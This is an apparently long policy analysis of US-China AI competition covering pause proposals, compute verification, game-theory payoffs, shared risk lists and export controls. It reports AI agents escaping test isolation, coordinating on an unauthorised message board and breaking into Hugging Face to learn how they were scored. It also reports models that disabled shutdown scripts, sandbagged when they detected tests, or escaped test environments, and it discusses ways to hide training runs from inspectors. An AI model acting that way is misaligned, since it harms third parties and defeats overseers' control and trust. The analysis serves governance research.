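Bessent refused a pause on the grounds that China would not pause. He was predicting what Beijing would do and assuming that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down alone. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same assumption in September when he warned that losing the edge over China would be a "national security threat", according to Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

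New estimates cast doubt on the assumption. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* in effect quantifies Sheehan's comparison with a speedboat and a water skier, estimating that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 to 14 months, if its developers could not follow American work closely. Suppose following American work is worth six months of progress to China. If American companies held back each new model for six extra months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

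ChinaTalk estimates that limits on compute or on AI-assisted research would reduce the United States' lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with American rules, partly because they would slow China too. These estimates depend on how China would develop frontier models without American ones to follow, which nobody has observed. If American laboratories only delay releases, the models will keep improving inside the companies. Delaying releases would protect the public from a bad product, but not from agents that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did.

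The prediction about Beijing is harder to judge because Washington has not made Beijing a specific offer. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, collects statements that suggest some openness. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries" and offered to discuss robust rules. MIRI chose these statements to show that China is willing, and none of them commits China to stopping a training run, but they are still hard to reconcile with Bessent's certainty.

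### Why Beijing sees no reason to stop

The China analyst Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains why Beijing might refuse joint limits. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have little compute and are progressing more slowly, so they believe AI development is still a long way from the point where it could run out of control. Policymakers also seem to see no imminent crisis, and concentrate on supply chains and on getting businesses to use AI. Meanwhile, the companies are trying to move faster to close the gap with the Americans.

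This may be changing. Chan reports that a senior official at the Chinese internet regulator recently warned of "extreme loss of control" and pointed to the American breakouts. Zhao told The Indian Express that China's newest AI safety guidance also names self-improvement and models that deceive their evaluators. But the guidance is voluntary. Regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an outside evaluator ongoing access while a model is in training.

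Many Chinese writers also suspect that a slowdown would keep their country in second place. Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan's Center for American Studies, told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Amodei gives him good grounds for suspicion by combining pacing with chip controls meant to preserve the US lead.

The design of a limit determines whether it would keep China in second place. If both countries accept the same ceiling on the scale of training, Chinese developers can keep working until they reach it, and the American lead mostly disappears. If both must wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, the leading country will probably keep its lead. Washington would therefore prefer the waiting period and Beijing would prefer the ceiling, even though either rule would apply equally to both countries. Negotiators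 could combine the two, for example by letting the country that is behind catch up to an agreed level before the waiting period applies to it, but the Trump administration would be unlikely to welcome that.

### What an inspector could count

Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that technical checks would let both countries pace their AI development without naively trusting each other. Large physical things are the easiest to check. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Only a few companies can make these chips, and satellites can photograph the enormous data centres that hold them, including their cooling equipment and power lines.

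A system based on tracking chips could work like this:

1. Each country declares how many AI chips it has and which data centres hold them.
2. The other country compares the declaration with sales records, satellite images and estimates of electricity use.
3. Equipment at the data centre records how the chips are working, in as much detail as both sides have agreed to.
4. When a job is large enough to matter, the owner declares its purpose, and inspectors repeat a small sample of the calculation to see whether the result matches.

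Counting chips alone would not reveal what they are used for. Sinha points out that, from outside, a data centre training the next model looks exactly like one answering users' questions. The later steps matter for this reason, but they are also the least mature. One line of research would build the check into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips with protected components that could show that their owner was following a rule, without revealing the model or its data.

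Earlier arms treaties restricted what each side could verify. Sinha recalls that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where the two sides could not reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit on AI development is SALT, the Soviet-American talks that capped missiles, which satellites could count. An AI treaty based on the same principle would start with chips and the largest training runs and leave research methods for later.

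### What would stay hidden

Algorithms are much harder to track than missiles. If a researcher finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute, every compute ceiling in the treaty immediately becomes too high, and the discovery could be stored on a memory stick. A laboratory could also test many ideas in small experiments well below the limit and save the best for a single large run after the agreement collapsed. This is presumably why the treaty draft would restrict dangerous research as well as training, but inspectors would then have to judge what thousands of scientists are working on.

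A secret site is somewhat easier to find if it has to be large. But a government could spread its chips over several ordinary-looking buildings, at some loss of efficiency, and mask their electricity use with that of a factory.

Smuggling makes chips harder to count, because many of the American chips that Chinese companies have obtained in violation of export controls will be missing even from accurately kept sales records. Beijing would have little reason to declare where these chips are, since American officials could use the list to find the smugglers. The trade dispute therefore affects a safety agreement even when nobody mentions chips in the talks. Washington could promise not to use declarations to enforce its export controls, but Congress would probably object.

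### What inspection would tell a rival

Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also learn things they were not supposed to. The United States would learn from a count of China's working chips how well its export controls were working and how many good chips Huawei could make. Training records might expose methods worth billions of dollars, and a map of data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage them.

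*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of such cooperation. Working together can expose sensitive information or improve a rival's AI more than one's own, and either side could hide a backdoor in jointly built equipment. The paper nevertheless concludes that verification research may be particularly well suited to cooperation between rivals. For example, two engineers, one from each country, can design a tamper-proof seal together without revealing how their countries train models, although using the seal in a real laboratory would be more delicate.

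The Open Skies Treaty dealt sensibly with a similar problem by letting countries fly over each other's territory with standard sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could examine the aircraft beforehand or insist on supplying its own. Similarly, the host of a data centre could supply monitoring equipment that reports only whether a job stayed within the limit, and the visitors could test it. Chinese officials would still worry about monitors on American-designed chips, and American officials would have similar doubts about monitors on Huawei's.

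### An illustrative example: when cheating pays

Checks that miss some violations may still be good enough. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Each country can keep a limit or race ahead. The first number in each cell is the United States' result.

| | China keeps the limit | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

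Without checks, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other keeps the limit, racing gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If the other races, racing gives 1 instead of 0. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept the limit. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it expresses Bessent's argument in numbers.

Now suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*. If they do, the other country also abandons the limit, both race, and the cheating country gets 1. Cheating therefore brings an average of 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 4 − 3*p*, while keeping the limit brings 3. Keeping the limit is therefore the better choice when *p* is more than one third. With a one-in-four chance of detection, cheating still brings more, at 3.25, but with an even chance it brings only 2.5.

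A one-third chance is far short of certainty, so critics who demand perfect verification may be asking for more than they need. But the calculation assumes that the other country is keeping the limit. If the United States expects China to cheat from the first day, it gets only *p* on average by holding back, because it gets 0 unless its inspectors notice, compared with 1 from racing. Inspections good enough to remove the temptation to cheat can therefore still leave a country afraid that the other is already cheating.

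Inspectors also have to catch cheating early. The 2025 study of hardware guarantees includes this in its model, which gives continued cooperation a value of 1 and a catastrophe 0. The first country to cheat has a better chance of winning the race if detection is slow. Suppose winning is worth 2 and losing nothing. If the other side notices quickly, the cheating country has about an even chance of winning, so cheating is worth about the same as cooperating, and any risk of catastrophe makes it worth less. If the country can build up a long secret lead and a 90 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.8, and only a risk of catastrophe above about 44 per cent would make it worse than cooperating. American models are six or seven months ahead, so a check that took a year to find a secret training run would be nearly useless to China, and not much better for the United States.

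### How fear of catastrophe changes the numbers

The example has so far treated racing as dangerous only to the loser. Suppose instead that any race, by one country or both, has a 15 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that harms both. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure, which is based on surveys of AI researchers' opinions because there are no past superintelligence disasters from which to estimate the risk.

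If each country would lose 4 points in the catastrophe, a race carries an expected loss of 0.6 points. Undetected cheating then brings 3.4 points instead of 4, and keeping the limit is the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds about 13 per cent. If each would lose 10 points, the expected loss is 1.5 and undetected cheating brings only 2.5. Neither country would then want to break a limit that the other was keeping, even if nobody could detect the breach.

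Yet each country would still race if the other did. Racing against a rival who races yields −0.5 points, while holding back yields −1.5, because the danger is the same either way and the country that holds back also loses the race. This changes if a second racer adds to the danger. If two racers raise the chance of catastrophe to 28 per cent, and a catastrophe counts as −10 points, joining the race yields −1.8 and holding back still yields −1.5. Each country then does better by keeping the limit, whatever the other does.

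Much of the argument about self-interest depends on that last assumption. Americans have a strong reason to hold back, even without a treaty, if they think an American laboratory might cause the disaster, but no reason to if they think a reckless Chinese laboratory will cause it anyway.

Roussel and colleagues use a more detailed model of this and find four kinds of outcome. Both countries may pause because the danger is so great, or both may race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. Both may prefer a pause, but each needs assurance that the other will pause too. Or the leader may pause while the country behind races to overtake it. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level, and weaker when winning brings less of an advantage. If Jeffrey Ding is right that AI will take decades to change armies, limits would therefore be easier to agree on,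 whereas Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" makes agreement harder.

Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which wants the ban they are studying, but anyone can repeat the analysis with different assumptions. A more serious weakness is that in the model, states can only pause or race, and most of Amodei's proposals lie between the two.

Sinha places Amodei's plan in the fourth outcome, in which the laggard sprints while export controls shorten the time it has to catch up. He argues that only greater fear of AI in Beijing, not fewer chips, would end such a race. This slightly overstates the case, because the model also includes the size of the gap, and a laggard with less chance of winning has less reason to sprint. But greater fear in Beijing would also reduce the need for inspectors, which chip controls cannot do. If Chan is right that the danger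 looks distant from Beijing, honest information about American AI accidents may do more for a joint limit than another round of controls.

### What would settle the argument over feasibility

People disagree about whether inspectors could detect cheating, but the two governments could test this. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured the size of a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to find out whether their methods worked. In an equivalent test for AI, one team would try to hide a forbidden training run in a working data centre, and a team from the other country would try to find it using only the agreed equipment. After enough rounds, both governments would be able to estimate how likely detection is and, just as important, how long it takes.

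The contest would not reveal whether a country had an undeclared data centre. For that, the governments would need better estimates of how many chips are missing from sales records and how much compute a dangerous model requires. If that amount keeps falling quickly, a limit that inspectors can enforce today might be unenforceable in three years. This is probably the best argument against relying on compute alone, and would also be a reason to start early and revise the ceiling often.

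Bessent's assumption about the American lead can also be tested. Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November until at least January and has paused the general release of new frontier models. If Chinese progress also slows, ChinaTalk's estimate becomes more plausible. This is a weak test, though, because Google is still releasing models that Chinese developers can learn from. A delay by all the leading American companies would be a much better test.

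Washington could test his prediction about Beijing by proposing one narrow limit, such as a requirement to test every frontier model for hacking skills before release, with the same inspections in both countries and no new chip restrictions. If Beijing refused even that, he would have much better evidence that China will not slow down. If it accepted, the two sides could use the limit to practise verification. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing AI dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. That work would not commit either government to slowing down, and it could begin before they agree on the purpose of a slowdown.

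## Which dangers are shared, and what can be told to a rival without helping it

Washington could propose a narrow limit to Beijing, such as a required hacking test, but the test makes sense only if both governments worry about the same attacks. They would also have to discuss it without teaching each other how to hack. Agreeing on the danger has become easier since 2024, but discussing it safely is still hard.

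### What each government fears

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic comparison of the two countries' fears in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They read these line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy discussed. They called the overlap on a topic strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings or priorities. Two of them rated each topic separately, then discussed their disagreements.

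Every major category of risk except privacy showed at least moderate overlap. The overlap was strong only for unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how a system works. It was moderate for dangerous capabilities, which include hacking and weapons. The two countries agreed less about remedies. For example, both required testing before and after release but tested for different things.

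The study is already dated. Many of its American passages come from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. It also predates all three editions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, the fullest official list of the AI risks that concern the Chinese government. The third edition came out on 14 September 2026, ten days before the Washington summit, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote that edition under the guidance of the internet regulator.

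The two governments now agree most closely about hacking. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI lets unskilled people order complex attacks in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail against them. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may start an attack on its own. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports that Trump's June order set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Yet each government also fears the other's hackers. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American officials worried about improving an adversary's cyber skills, and TC260's framework says that uneven AI development upsets the balance of security in cyberspace, presumably a reference to the American lead.

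The United States and China used to differ more on **biological and chemical weapons**. In 2024 TC260 mentioned these weapons in one version of a safety standard but dropped the mention from a later draft. CAICT tested whether models gave out information about hazardous chemicals, but it treated this as forbidden content, in the same group as gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much a model would help an attacker beyond what the internet already offers. A model that recites a page from a chemistry textbook might therefore fail the Chinese test but pass the American one, because the page is already available in university libraries.

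China has since moved closer to the American approach. The 2025 edition of the framework covered misuse for weapons of mass destruction (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In February 2026 CAICT added "misuse in dangerous domains" to its tests, along with deception and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In September Concordia AI reported that the Chinese regulator had flagged risks from combining AI with biology. But China's arms control white paper raised the danger of AI and dual-use chemicals and left out other weapons, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. On the American side, CAISI's risk team treats a major terrorist attack with AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical weapons as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026).

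Scientists from both countries have already grouped hacking and biological misuse together. At an IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026, they warned that non-state groups with limited technical skills could master some state-level hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

The Chinese documents have changed most in how they treat **loss of control**. The 2024 framework described a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and the 2025 edition added a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2026 edition also describes past cases in which models altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down, or deliberately performed worse because they had detected a test. The drafters also worry that self-improving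 AI may develop faster than people can foresee.

Beijing may still consider loss of control a remote danger. Concordia AI reported that, before the summer of 2026, a major think tank with ties to the state ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that AI safety had risen on the government's agenda but that officials were still undecided about it. American companies discuss loss of control far more, but the Trump administration has resisted slowing AI development over it. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them.

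Both governments say they want to avoid **military error**. They have agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In September, Sun Lei, a Chinese envoy to the United Nations, urged caution with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But a government can sincerely want to avoid an accidental war and still buy systems that might cause one. In June, Trump ordered the American military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

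The lists differ most on **political disruption**. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, Framework 3.0 names "cognitive warfare" (attempts to influence how a population thinks) and illegal content that threatens ideological security, neither of which appears in American documents. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American AI companies worried about models that are too good at persuasion, a danger that Chinese documents hardly mentioned. Yet Chinese regulators have long paid special attention to algorithms that can mobilise the public. Beijing's concern sounds similar to that of the American companies, but it also covers true statements that Beijing does not want people to read.

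Framework 3.0 also lists export controls by "individual countries" among the risks built into AI itself, because the controls could cut off supplies of chips and software. Chen Yixin's essay, published the day before, made a similar complaint. If the two governments used the framework as their agenda, American chip controls would be on the list of dangers, which no American negotiator could accept. A shared list would therefore have to be much shorter. Its most likely entries are hacking by criminals, weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that escape control.

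### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. The independent evaluator METR investigated, and its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

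Chinese officials took notice. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that get out of test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later Framework 3.0 described models that had exploited weaknesses in a test environment and entered outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 did not name OpenAI or any other company. It may have left out names to be tactful before a summit, but the general description is also accurate, because Chinese models can do similar things. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Standard reported.

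The incident is a good candidate for a shared danger because no government ordered it and neither government gained from it. A stronger model with the same behavior could do much more damage, and it could attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American company. The incident also avoids much of the argument over definitions, because officials in both countries would presumably agree that hundreds of agents were out of control when they attacked a company unrelated to their task.

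The clean-up showed how hard it is to separate safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. In CAISI's tests, the same model's safeguards had failed to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. An investigator has to ask many of the same questions as an attacker, so a model that refuses the attacker may refuse the investigator too.

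### How safety research can help a rival

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes three ways in which AI safety research, too, can make a rival's models more capable.

Some methods can make a model both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that get higher ratings. A developer can use this to make a chatbot refuse to help a poisoner, give an engineer more useful answers, or repeat Communist Party doctrine.

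A test that measures how well a model hacks can also be used to train a model to hack, because it gives the developer a set of tasks and a way to score them.

Safety research can also produce insights that later have other uses. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, mainly to find out whether it is safe. In a few cases, their discoveries have inspired designs that were more efficient but no safer. This matters especially with China, because a more efficient design is most useful to a developer that is short of chips.

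RAND's broader worry is that making AI safer might encourage riskier uses, just as better seatbelts and brakes might encourage people to drive faster. If Chinese models became more reliable, the Chinese army might use them in places where it does not dare to now, and they could still fail there and set off a crisis. Similarly, if an American hospital buys an AI system that makes half as many mistakes as the old one, but then removes the doctor who used to check the results, patients may be worse off.

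The usual objection is that Chinese researchers are very good and will discover most of these things anyway. RAND accepts this but thinks that even a few months could matter, particularly if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. Progress has sped up a great deal since RAND published this in January 2025, which makes a few months' lead more valuable. Faster progress also strengthens the case for sharing, because it makes an accident in a Chinese laboratory more dangerous to Americans.

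RAND recommends that talks start with less technical subjects, such as risk management, red lines and how to run a safety institute. Americans could also learn from these talks, since China already requires companies to report some AI incidents.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

RAND compares the problem with permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from going off unless someone with authority unlocks it. They protect against a rogue officer or a thief. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

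In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs for warhead locks with the Soviet Union, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who rely on a study by Jeffrey Ding. Both countries could see the benefit, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons or helping Soviet engineers build bigger ones.

The United States did not share the technology with China or Pakistan in the same way, although in RAND's view the circumstances generally favoured sharing. One reason was that American experts had worked less with their counterparts in those countries. American officials also feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it would keep more of them ready to fire, increasing the overall danger.

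The case is encouraging for AI because it shows that a government can benefit from making a bitter rival safer. But few AI safety methods are as separate from the dangerous part as a lock is from a warhead. The closest equivalent may be containment, the methods that keep an agent inside its test environment. An American engineer could explain how to cut off a test computer from the internet without revealing how to train the model that runs on it. Training with human feedback is much harder to separate, because it changes the model itself and often makes it more useful.

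Pakistan's case is harder to apply to AI. Good containment might persuade a Chinese laboratory to test a more dangerous model than it otherwise would, just as good locks might have persuaded Pakistan to keep its weapons ready. But better containment is unlikely to speed Chinese laboratories up, because they are already building stronger models as fast as they can, with or without American advice, and fear of accidents does not seem to be holding them back much.

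The history also suggests that American and Chinese experts would benefit from meeting early. If they first meet after a disaster, they will have to decide in a hurry what to tell people they do not know.

### Four kinds of joint research, and their risks

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of technical AI safety in which rivals might work together:

- **Verification mechanisms** check whether a claim about an AI system is true, for example how much compute a developer used to train it.
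- **Protocols** are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident.
- **Infrastructure** is the equipment and software that researchers use, from testing programs to a shared computing centre.
- **Evaluations** measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

They rated each area for four risks. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, which would bother a country that wanted to keep such gains to itself or thought them too dangerous for anyone. It could help the rival more than the country itself. It could expose sensitive non-AI information, such as the weak points of a power grid. Or it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

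| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Greater gain for the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

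Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. They still carry some risk, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

Working with a rival on verification is nearly as safe. Inspectors can agree beforehand on what they will check, so they need not learn anything new about the model. The main dangers are that they might see a data centre's security systems, or that somebody might hide a way to fake compliance in the verification software. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find its flaws.

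Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has so many uses. A rival could train a hacking model at a computing centre shared for safety experiments, although its partners would be more likely to notice than if it had used its own machines. A program that only records test results is much less risky.

How much sensitive knowledge an evaluation reveals depends on its subject. Experts need to know a lot about biological weapons to design a good test for them, and they may pass on some of that knowledge. Testing whether a model invents facts or treats people unfairly involves few secrets. Evaluators also develop elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting the best possible performance from a model, and developers can use these to improve their products. Years ago, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers later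 built that instruction into their products.

No rating is worse than moderate, which should reassure people who regard any cooperation with China as reckless. However, the ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately rated only the risks, not the benefits. The missing benefit ratings matter for protocols, because a procedure that both sides already know may not make anyone much safer. A joint hacking test would be riskier but might prevent a disaster. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against working on evaluations.

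American and Chinese researchers already share a good deal of research. They collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China became the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. Four scholars from Tsinghua and two Shanghai institutes served with Americans on the steering committee for Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). A government that wants to keep a method secret has to act before its researchers publish it.

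### A worked example: testing a model for hacking skills

Suppose an American laboratory tests models on 50 programs, each with a hidden security flaw, and restricts the release of any model that finds more than ten of the flaws. If Chinese experts ask about the test, how much should the laboratory tell them?

The Americans could start by saying only that the test exists. Chinese developers would learn that the Americans take the danger seriously enough to test for it, which might encourage them to do the same. They would learn almost nothing about how to build a better hacking model. It is already widely known that models can find flaws in software, because Anthropic has publicly promoted this skill in Mythos.

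If both countries used the same **pass mark** of ten flaws, each would have some idea of when the other would hold back a model. But the number means little by itself, because ten easy flaws are very different from ten hard ones. It would give a Chinese developer a target but little help in reaching it. The greater danger is that a developer in either country trains its model to stop at nine flaws to stay under the limit.

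Sharing **the test procedure** would do far more for safety. It includes how the testers isolate the model, how many attempts they allow, which tools they provide, and how they check that a flaw is real. The number of attempts alone can change the result. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of finding a particular flaw on each independent attempt. A laboratory that lets it try once will probably miss the danger. After 20 attempts, the chance that it has found the flaw at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The 20-attempt figure is a better measure of the danger because an attacker can let the model try as often as he likes.

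The Americans could share the number of attempts, the scoring and the isolation methods with little risk. Sharing the prompts and tools that get the best performance out of the model is riskier, because they would work just as well in a real attack. But withholding them could also make the world more dangerous, because Chinese testers may then underestimate their own model. The testers might see it find eight flaws, release it as open weights, and discover a month later that hackers with better tools can make it find 30.

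With **the questions themselves**, Chinese testers could run the same test and compare results. But a developer could also train a model on the 50 programs, and each correct answer would help the model improve. The test might then be worthless, because nobody could tell whether the model had learned to find flaws or had only memorised these ones. If any of the flaws remained unrepaired in real software, the questions would also help attackers exploit them. Retired questions about flaws that everyone has fixed would be safer to share. The Chinese model could also take the American test in a sealed computing environment, where neither side would see the other's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues point to early trials which suggest that such an environment can keep test data private.

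**The model's results** reveal more to a rival if the model has not been released. Suppose the latest American model finds 42 of the 50 flaws. Chinese banks could learn from the score alone that they need to repair their systems quickly. If the model is already public, sharing the score gives away very little, because other people can test the model themselves. Concordia AI, for example, already monitors the hacking risks of both American and Chinese models, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. But the score of an unreleased model would show Beijing how far ahead the laboratory is.

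A full record of the test would be the most useful thing to a rival because it would show step by step how the model found each flaw. If the Americans shared it, people could learn from it and developers could train other models on it, which is distillation. The record would also let Chinese experts look for signs of deception or attempts to escape, but the Americans could describe those in a short summary and withhold the rest.

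### Where the line could go

The risk of sharing information seems to depend more on whether a rival could use it to build a system, or only to check or contain one, than on whether the subject is labelled "safety". A test's pass mark, the number of attempts and the isolation methods are mostly useful for checking and containing. Elicitation techniques, current test questions and full records are also useful for building.

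The two governments describe hacking more similarly than any other danger, but it is among the hardest to discuss in detail. They agree less about how urgent loss of control is, yet engineers could say quite a lot about keeping agents contained without making anyone's models smarter, though engineers should fix a weakness in a test environment before telling a rival about it. Discussing the Hugging Face break-in would therefore be a more promising start than exchanging hacking tests, especially if the discussion focused on how the agents got out of isolation and left out how they attacked.

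People mostly judge the doubtful cases by expert opinion and a few examples, but researchers could test them by experiment. Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so an American team could try to improve one of these models using the information that Washington is considering sharing, while a second team worked on the same model without it. If the first team's model turned out much safer than the second's but hardly better at hacking, the case for sharing would be strong. The experiment could underestimate the risk, because a large Chinese laboratory might get more out of the information than a small team could in a month.

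The same experiment would measure both sides of the trade that Matt Sheehan would accept, in which a rival's models become much safer and slightly more capable. Nobody yet knows the size of either effect for any actual technique. Whether the trade is acceptable may also depend on the danger, since a slight gain in the ability to design viruses may do harm that a slight gain in writing essays would not.

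It would help to know how often interpretability discoveries have led to more efficient models. If this has happened three times in a thousand papers, a general ban on cooperation would be hard to justify. It would also help to compare when American and Chinese researchers independently found the same safety methods. If Chinese researchers usually find a method two months after the Americans, keeping it secret would delay them by two months, and the US government would have to decide whether that delay was worth leaving Chinese models less safe in the meantime.

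RAND's concern about seatbelts and brakes is the hardest to test because it depends on what people do with a safer model. An experiment showing that a model makes fewer mistakes cannot show whether a general will then trust it with a missile battery. American officials had to guess when they decided not to share nuclear locks with Pakistan, and they would have to guess again with Chinese AI. They could reduce the risk by sharing containment methods for laboratories before sharing anything that makes AI more reliable in the field.

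## Whether chip controls, model access bans and distillation charges serve security or competition

So far the two governments have withheld far more from each other than they have shared. Washington restricts chips and, for a few weeks in June 2026, restricted American models too. Beijing restricts minerals, foreign chips and foreign software. Each government calls its own measures security and the other's an attack on a competitor. An outsider could put the same questions to all of them:

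1. What danger do the people behind the measure name?
2. Would the same rule bind a domestic firm?
3. Has anyone traded the measure for a commercial concession?

No single answer settles whether a measure serves security or competition. A rule that applies only to foreigners may be reasonable when the danger depends on who owns the technology, and a government may trade away even a measure it sincerely adopted for security if it is offered enough in return. But together the answers can show how far the stated danger explains the measure.

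### The small yard and how it grew

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, and components for Chinese supercomputers. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. BIS argued that China used such chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning, and to commit human rights abuses.

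The Biden administration presented the chip controls as part of its "small yard, high fence" policy, but Jake Sullivan had given a broader reason three weeks before they came out. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The controls therefore had both a military and a competitive purpose from the beginning, although Sullivan would have called the lead a security matter too. Beijing saw only the competitive purpose, and the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning accused Washington of abusing export controls to keep its technological hegemony.

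BIS has since issued several more rounds of rules, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes. The main additions were:

- **October 2023:** slower chips, including some that Nvidia had designed to fit just under the first limits.
- **December 2024:** high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.
- **January 2025:** chips sold almost anywhere in the world, and the weights of the most advanced closed models, under Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced this rule.
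- **May 2026:** chips sold to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China.
- **November 2026:** chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

Washington can add to the list without stretching the idea of security. If the danger is that the Chinese army will use fast chips, that danger is much the same whether a company imports the chips or rents them in Malaysia, so restricting rentals is part of the same policy. The additions are better judged by whether each still fits the danger that BIS named in 2022 than by the length of the list.

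The November rule fits it only loosely. It applies when a data centre gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Nvidia's H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 chips would reach the limit. American laboratories now run clusters of more than 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The rule will therefore cover a Chinese online retailer improving its product recommendations as well as a laboratory training a frontier model.

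BIS could reply that a low limit stops a laboratory from renting small amounts of computing power from many providers, and that 760 fast chips can run a hacking model for many people, but it did not make that case when it announced the rule. BIS (2026) wrote that the rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, and it named no danger more specific than threats to national security. The announcement ends with a description of the bureau's mission, which includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership".

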